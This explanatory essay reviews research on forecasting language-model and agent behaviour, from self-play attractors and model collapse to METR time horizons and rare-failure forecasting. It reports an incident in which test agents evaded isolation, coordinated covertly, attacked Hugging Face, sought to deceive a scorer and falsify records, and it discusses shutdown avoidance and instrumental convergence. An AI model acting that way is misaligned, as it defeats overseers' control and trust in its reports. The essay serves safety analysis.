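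Debates on different topics also did not generally move closer together, as they would under a strict attractor. The spread across topics shrank for three models and grew for the other five, including a 2.6-fold increase for Claude Opus 4.5. Six models had exactly the same spread at the first turn, presumably because that turn was the shared opening text. Models with different writing habits would diverge from a shared opening as soon as they began to write, whether or not an attractor existed.

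Two checks suggest that the model itself has a lasting effect. The models still separated in the same general way when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", so the debating roles alone did not cause the separation. When Ko and Geiping repeated selected debates with three seeds, the runs returned to similar regions. The results were also broadly the same with a different embedding program.

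The paper is inconsistent about how many models it covers. The abstract gives seven, the methods list ten and the separation scores cover eight. Seven models took part in debates between different models. The eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, debated only copies of itself, and for just ten turns because of its cost.

### Unequal pull between different models

When different models debated each other, Ko and Geiping measured how far each moved towards its partner's usual endpoint. Let s_A and s_B be the points where the two models end up in self-play, and m the point where A ends up after debating B. The pull on A is

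α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A)/‖s_B − s_A‖²

It is 0 if A does not move towards B's usual endpoint and 1 if it moves the whole way in that direction. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano.

These values should be compared with a baseline of about 0.5 rather than zero, so a moderate pull does not prove that one model influenced the other. Suppose there were no influence, and m, s_A and s_B were three random points from the same broad cloud. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, such points are all about the same distance apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. The point m would then lie opposite the middle of the line from s_A to s_B, which gives a pull of about 0.5.

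The distance between the partners' final replies is better evidence, because random points would show no average change. It averaged 23.6% less than the distance between the same two models' self-play endpoints. The reduction was 68% for the pair GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart.

In four of Claude Haiku's five pairings, its partner clearly moved further than it did. In the fifth, with Qwen 3.5, the difference was too small to tell which model moved further. The evidence that GPT-4.1 nano is easily led is weaker, because it debated only one other model.

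Haiku also commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and under its influence its partners began to do the same. In Anthropic's own tests of Haiku 4.5, the conversation itself was the main topic in 50% of its open-ended self-play. Because two groups using different prompts and methods found the same habit, it is a reasonable forecast for new conversations with this model.

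Ko and Geiping found that, across the debates as a whole, average agreement with the previous reply rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the last ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. Direct rebuttals fell from about 16% of the argument to 6%. Someone who sets two models to criticise each other's work could therefore expect the criticism to fade.

### Repeated paraphrasing

The clearest recurring states come from a simpler process, in which a model rewrites a text and then repeatedly rewrites its own output. The model sees only the latest version, so the process can return exactly to an earlier state, unlike a growing conversation.

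In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences for 15 rounds. In each round, the model wrote ten candidates and passed the most probable one to the next round. The versions soon began to alternate between two forms. In a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, the wording changed from a "safeguard" against a majority "dominating" the minority to a "protection" against "overpowering" it, then changed back in the following version.

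The group measured the difference d between two versions by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, adjusted for length. The strength of the cycle is

τ = 1 − average of d(T_i, T_(i−2))

where T_i is the version after round i. A perfect alternation gives 1. Scores on English sentences included 0.60 for Llama 3 with 70 billion weights and 0.83 for GPT-4o mini. A text that never changed would also score 1, so τ alone doesn't prove that the text alternates. The additional evidence is that each version resembled the one two rounds earlier more than the one just before it.

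A model that always gives the same output for the same input must eventually enter a cycle if the number of possible texts is finite, but the cycle is surprisingly short. If a sentence had N valid paraphrases and the model gave each a fixed, randomly chosen successor among them, the final cycle would average about √(πN/8) versions, or roughly 600 if N is a million.

Wang and colleagues attribute the short cycle to the reversibility of paraphrasing. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. The model has to change the text, so it moves from its most probable wording to its second most probable and then back. In the first rounds, the model gave a low probability to returning from the current version to the previous one. Later, going back became about as probable as going forward.

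If reversibility is the cause, other reversible tasks should also produce cycles. The group tested four on paragraphs, and τ was 0.87 for translating back and forth, 0.86 for polishing, 0.83 for clarifying and 0.65 for making informal text formal. The cycle also persisted when they picked one of four prompts at random in each round, or alternated between four different models. It is unclear how far this result extends. Ko and Geiping cite Tacheny (2026), who found that prompt wording strongly influenced whether repeated rewriting converged or kept producing new variations.

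### Which claims pass the four tests

The four tests of an attractor claim described earlier give very different results for the three patterns:

| Claim | Clear definition | Return after disturbance | Control parameter | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiritual bliss | No agreed one | Unknown | None established | No |
| Each model's own debate ending | Yes, but the regions overlap | Unknown | None established | No |
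| Alternating paraphrases | Yes | Largely | Temperature, with no known threshold | Yes, for other reversible tasks |

The safety tests of Claude Opus 4 suggest that spiritual bliss had a wide basin of attraction, since some conversations reached it from unrelated tasks. But this doesn't show whether a conversation would return to bliss after being disturbed. To test that, a researcher could interrupt a blissful conversation with an arithmetic problem and see whether the copies go back to discussing cosmic unity. In the debates, the researcher could bring in a different partner for a few turns and then restore the original one.

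The alternation continued even when the prompt or model changed in every round of paraphrasing, which is a harsher disturbance than a single interruption. Raising the sampling temperature made GPT-4o mini's versions differ more, but Wang and colleagues report that the alternation persists at higher temperatures, and they identify no temperature at which it ends.

### Drift away from the assistant persona

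The final stage of training teaches a chatbot to write as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. In long conversations, a model can gradually leave this character, which researchers call persona drift. Ko and Geiping cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 within eight rounds of self-play. They also cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who found a direction in models' internal numbers, the "Assistant Axis", along which models drift during long conversations. This drift was especially noticeable when the conversation turned to the model's own nature or involved a vulnerable user.

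One possible reason is that the instructions become a smaller share of the text as it grows. Instructions of 200 tokens make up half of a 400-token text but only 1% of a 20,000-token one, so later replies may depend more on the recent conversation. This would fit the amplification argument, since each reply becomes part of the text the model imitates in the next one.

Drift makes short tests a poor guide to long conversations, because a developer who checks single replies, even thousands of them, measures the model only near its starting point. By tracking a model's position on the Assistant Axis during a conversation, a developer might be able to see that it is leaving its usual character, but couldn't tell from this which character it will adopt.

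### Training on a model's own output

In the cases so far, the model's weights stay fixed while its text is fed back into its input. Farid points out that the loop can also run through training, when text from one model becomes training data for the next. The simplest version of this training loop has an exact solution.

Suppose that the "model" is a normal distribution, the bell curve. Draw 100 values from it, calculate their mean and variance, and use these to define the next distribution. The average squared distance of the values from their own mean is, on average, only 99% of the true variance, because their own mean lies closer to them than the true mean does. Each generation therefore loses 1% of the expected variance. After 100 generations,

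0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so about 37% remains. A typical chain does worse than this average. Its variance falls to about 13%, because a few lucky chains keep much more and raise the mean. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the 1% loss on average, but the typical chain still shrinks to about 36%.

The centre also drifts, because each sample's mean differs slightly from that of the distribution it was drawn from. After 100 generations, the centre has typically moved 0.8 of the original standard deviation. If the process continues long enough, the distribution shrinks towards a single value. A forecaster can be confident that the distribution will narrow, but can't predict what that value will be.

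Language models trained on their own output can lose many rare words and facts. A phrase that appears in one in 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000. A model that only counted the phrases in that sample could never produce it again. Neural networks can still give some probability to phrases they haven't seen, so they may not lose it completely.

In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues used the name "model collapse" for the decline of models trained on earlier models' output. They fine-tuned a small language model on real text, trained the next one on the first model's output, and so on. Later generations became worse at predicting real text. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in every round.

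In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that the usual experiments were unrealistic because each generation's text replaced the previous data. When they added the new text to the old instead, the language models they tested did not collapse.

The normal distribution shows why this helps. Suppose that each generation adds its 100 values to a growing collection that includes the 100 original ones. Generation t then multiplies the expected variance by

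1 − 0.01/(t + 1)²

The losses are 0.25%, 0.11%, 0.06% and so on. Even after infinitely many generations, they add up to less than 0.7%, because each new batch is a smaller share of the collection.

Keeping data from earlier generations protects against random sampling errors but only partly against a consistent bias. For a normal distribution, sampling at a temperature of 0.9 multiplies the variance by 0.9. If each generation's data replace the last, about 32% of the expected variance remains after ten generations. If the data accumulate instead, about 65% remains after 100 generations, but it keeps falling. To forecast whether a chain of models will collapse, a developer therefore needs to know how the generated text was sampled or selected, as well as whether the original data were kept.

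## Which tendencies of autonomous agents can be forecast

An autonomous agent takes many actions in a row without a person approving each one. Unlike two copies of a model left to chat, it usually has a task, so a forecaster who knows what it is trying to do may be able to predict the outcome without predicting the individual steps.

### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, imagines the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't help him predict the next move, but he can predict from it that Kasparov will probably win.

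Chess ratings put a number on this. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Kasparov's highest rating was 2851, so against a grandmaster rated 2551 his expected score would have been 0.85. The calculation uses only the results of earlier games.

The argument that an agent will succeed because it is intelligent is much weaker if nobody has measured its ability beforehand. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people use "intelligence" to explain anything, as they once used "magic". It contrasts this with saying that a cheetah will win a race because it is fast. Someone can time the cheetah before the race, just as a chess rating measures Kasparov's skill before a game.

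The forecaster must also know the agent's goal. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of Yudkowsky's essay compares Kasparov with a pinball machine. The odds of each bounce are enough to prove that the ball will reach the bottom, but to predict the result of the chess game, one must also know that Kasparov is trying to win. If he were trying to lose to a child, his skill would make a loss more likely. Exact odds for his move in every possible position would also be enough to predict the result, but nobody has them. A trained network's goal is harder to establish than its skill, because engineers choose what training rewards but don't write the resulting goal.

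### Instrumental convergence

Some predictions about an agent may not require knowing its exact goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain tendencies, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless their designers counteracted them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence. For example, more computing power would help both an agent that proves theorems and one that sells shoes, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off.

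Suppose an agent can either allow itself to be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, one of those three will rank first 75% of the time. If keeping running leaves 99 outcomes open instead of three, the figure is 99%. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

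The calculation assumes that the agent chooses its actions by how well they serve a lasting goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, question whether language models do this. They describe a model as a dynamical system that has to be trained to act as an optimiser, which consistently pushes towards one objective. They don't expect models to do this without considerable effort, because almost no dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective.

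The calculation also treats goals as random, but training selects them. A trained agent might value staying within its permissions highly. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that the urge to dominate is a product of evolution and that AI systems need not share it. Defenders reply that the argument only requires access and resources to be useful, whether or not the agent has such an urge. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow calculated that an agent with random desires would lean towards keeping its options open, but he doesn't think this makes a catastrophe almost certain.

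Costs matter as well. An agent asked to add two numbers gains nothing from a second server.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five predictions, including Omohundro's paper. His prediction is difficult to check because it gives no date or rate, and an agent may show none of the tendencies simply because its designers counteracted them. An incident in 2026 nevertheless provided a rough test.

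### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published that August, describe the incident. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

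The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to use a specified software weakness to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions and left messages for one another in a shared software store. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

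Impossible tasks contributed greatly to the incident. No OpenAI model had previously solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR concluded that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the test's automatic scorer worked, although OpenAI had at first reported that they were trying to steal solutions. Within about four hours, the agents had found a general way to work out any flag. But in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the attack did not improve the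 agents' scores.

Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the agents' most common stated reason for joining was to learn about the scorer. Other reasons were to find solutions to particular tasks and to obtain shared credentials or computing infrastructure. OpenAI, however, names looking up solutions online as a primary driver.

Both accounts rely heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that caused their actions. METR could not rerun the main model, so it could not test whether telling the agents that nobody would check their methods would have stopped the attack. It also used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack.

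### What the theory anticipated

The theory correctly predicted the general kind of behaviour. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. Cheating for a higher score was already a known behaviour. OpenAI recalls a boat-racing program from about a decade earlier that kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race.

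Instrumental convergence cannot be used to predict when or how such an attack will happen. A member of the LessWrong team, commenting on the forum's copy of METR's report, had expected agents to pursue arbitrary goals ruthlessly and deceptively, but had not foreseen details such as agents recruiting others that had nearly used up their budgets. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five mistaken assumptions she held after the first news of the attack. They were about the number of agents, the amount of messaging, the agents' aims, their readiness to help one another and their attempts to falsify their own records. The general theory had therefore not been enough even to reconstruct a past event.

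The theory can be made to fit almost any behaviour if we attribute a goal to an agent only after seeing what it did. For example, some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, and several ended their runs early as a result. This contradicts the prediction of self-preservation if each agent's goal was its own score, but fits the theory if the goal was the success of the group. The same problem affects explanations of the agents' interest in the scorer, since an agent whose goal is a high score has reason to study the scorer, while an agent whose goal is to exploit the software as instructed does not.

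A simpler explanation is that the agents may have been repeating a habit learned in training. OpenAI found that searching for hidden files and probing the limits of the system had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. If, for example, instrumental convergence gave a 90% chance of such an incident and learned habit gave 80%, seeing the incident would multiply the odds in favour of instrumental convergence over learned habit by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1.

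A fairer test would give agents a new kind of task, one for which training had never rewarded gaining extra access. As with claims about attractors, researchers would have to state beforehand what they expect the agents to seek and what result would count against the theory.

Measurements of the conditions are more useful to a developer than the theory alone. OpenAI later found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software, so a rate measured in one setting may be badly wrong for another. The list of unsolved tasks was also available before the test. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the sighting was.

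Cotra has since forecast that by about February 2027, leading agents will probably be capable of setting up a "rogue deployment", a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company. This could be tested with a clear definition and a controlled exercise. She also writes that the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover, but that claim can't be tested because there is no scale for measuring the distance to a takeover.

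### The length of tasks agents can complete

A forecast based on skill needs something like a chess rating for agents. METR's time horizon comes closest. METR measures how long a set of tasks takes skilled people, then finds the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. It fits an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a long horizon can still be unreliable. With h = 12 hours and β = 1, it has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 3-hour task, and it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 7 minutes.

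The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the rate depends on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives the doubling times in this table. The last column extrapolates each trend from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026 to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 160 hours |
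|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 |

The dates are 13 months apart, even though all three rates come from the same data. Later estimates fall between the first two. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour. At that rate, the horizon should have reached 1.7 hours by August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and 3.3 hours by February 2026. It actually reached about 3.6 and 12 hours. A doubling time of four months would have given 8 hours for February 2026, which is much closer but still too low. The forecast of exponential growth held up, but the long-run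 rate greatly underestimated growth over the next year.

In March 2026 METR fixed a modelling problem, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, a small change compared with a 12-fold rise in a year.

By May 2026, METR had estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to be at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably. To find the point at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent often fails, and each such task could take a skilled person several days. Until METR has more such tasks, nobody can use this measure to tell whether growth has continued, sped up or slowed down.

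### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Knowing what an agent can do doesn't tell a developer how often it will do something harmful. A small test will usually miss a very rare failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the prompt produces the harmful behaviour. This probability can be measured even when it is far too small for the behaviour to appear in a single reply.

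The method has four steps:

1. Measure p for each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them against ln n, where a score is "one in n" if a fraction 1/n of prompts score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

The line is ψ = c + k ln n, where c and k are the fitted constants. Undoing the conversion gives

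−ln p(n) = e^(−c) × n^(−k)

A straight line is plausible because the upper tails of many distributions come to resemble that of the Gumbel distribution, for which the relationship is a straight line. This result comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a p of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. The law predicts that each further tenfold increase in prompts will cut this number by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should have a p of about 1.7%.

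Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, and made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts. Their forecasts of the highest p covered up to 90,000 prompts, and their forecasts of the chance of at least one failure covered up to 500,000. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. These are the typical errors, converted from the averages of their logarithms:

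| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the prompts | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts with p above a threshold | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

The bell curve does badly because it describes the dangerous prompts poorly, even though it describes the ordinary ones well. It also underestimated the highest p 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line, and underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating.

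A factor of 50 is still a large error. The forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error was calculated from the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The results were better with more data, with 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten. The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual prompt can tilt it.

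The group also tested whether different instructions would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of such an answer was off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one, the error was 0.14, not much better than the 0.18 from the bell curve. The test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

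None of these forecasts went beyond 500,000 prompts, whereas a popular chatbot may receive billions. The test prompts came from the same source as the prompts used to make the forecasts. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users find new uses or attackers adapt.

The July intrusion violated another assumption. If prompts lead to failures independently, the chance of at least one failure is

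1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 prompts has an independent one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, but two or more failures would have separate causes. On the message board, one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. A forecast for isolated agents might have correctly estimated the chance that one would misbehave but greatly underestimated how many would follow.

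### Consistent and random errors

A developer also needs to know whether an agent will fail the same way each time. Hägele and colleagues measure this by splitting an agent's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the agent's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the agent's mistakes are all consistent and 1 if they are all random.

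Suppose a coding agent passes an automated test with probability q, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The correct result is 1, so the average squared error is 1 − q. The average result is q, so bias² is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q), which add up to 1 − q. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each test has an error-incoherence (variance divided by total error) of ½. An agent that always passes half the tests and always fails the others has the same overall score, but an error-incoherence of zero. A forecaster who has watched both agents can predict which tests the second will fail, but only the odds that the first will fail a given test.

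The group tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more random on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions tend to be harder, so the group also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were clearly more random, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

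This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes random errors. A model may write more when it has no clear route to the answer, and that difficulty, rather than the length, would then cause the errors. This reading is supported by the fact that error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the group allowed the models more reasoning.

Adding up many small random errors would not produce the pattern either. Suppose that each step adds the same small bias b and an independent random error of typical size s. After n steps, bias² is n²b² and variance is ns², so the error-incoherence is

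1/(1 + nb²/s²)

This share falls as n grows. If b is a tenth of s, the share is 50% after 100 steps and 9% after 1,000. The measured rise therefore needs another explanation, and one possible explanation is that later steps build on an early choice. The coding agents described earlier behaved this way, as their attempts soon diverged and led to different solutions. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism.

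The errors of larger models are not consistently less random. In the Qwen3 family, errors became less random with model size on easy questions but tended to become more random on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. The group also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a simple curved surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so the remaining errors became more random.

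For long tasks, a developer should expect to forecast the probability of failure more accurately than the kind of failure. Averaging several answers reduces the variance in proportion to their number, but this rarely works for actions, because averaging can't undo an action such as deleting a database.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for badly specified goals, which their tasks were chosen to avoid. If training rewards something other than what developers want, bias could come to dominate the models' errors as they improve. The ExploitGym agents showed both kinds of failure. They overwrote one another's work and spent days evading a check that didn't exist, but hundreds of them also pursued the same unintended aim. Developers can repeat a task to measure how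 random an agent's errors are, but this won't reveal a consistent error if the scorer counts it as success.
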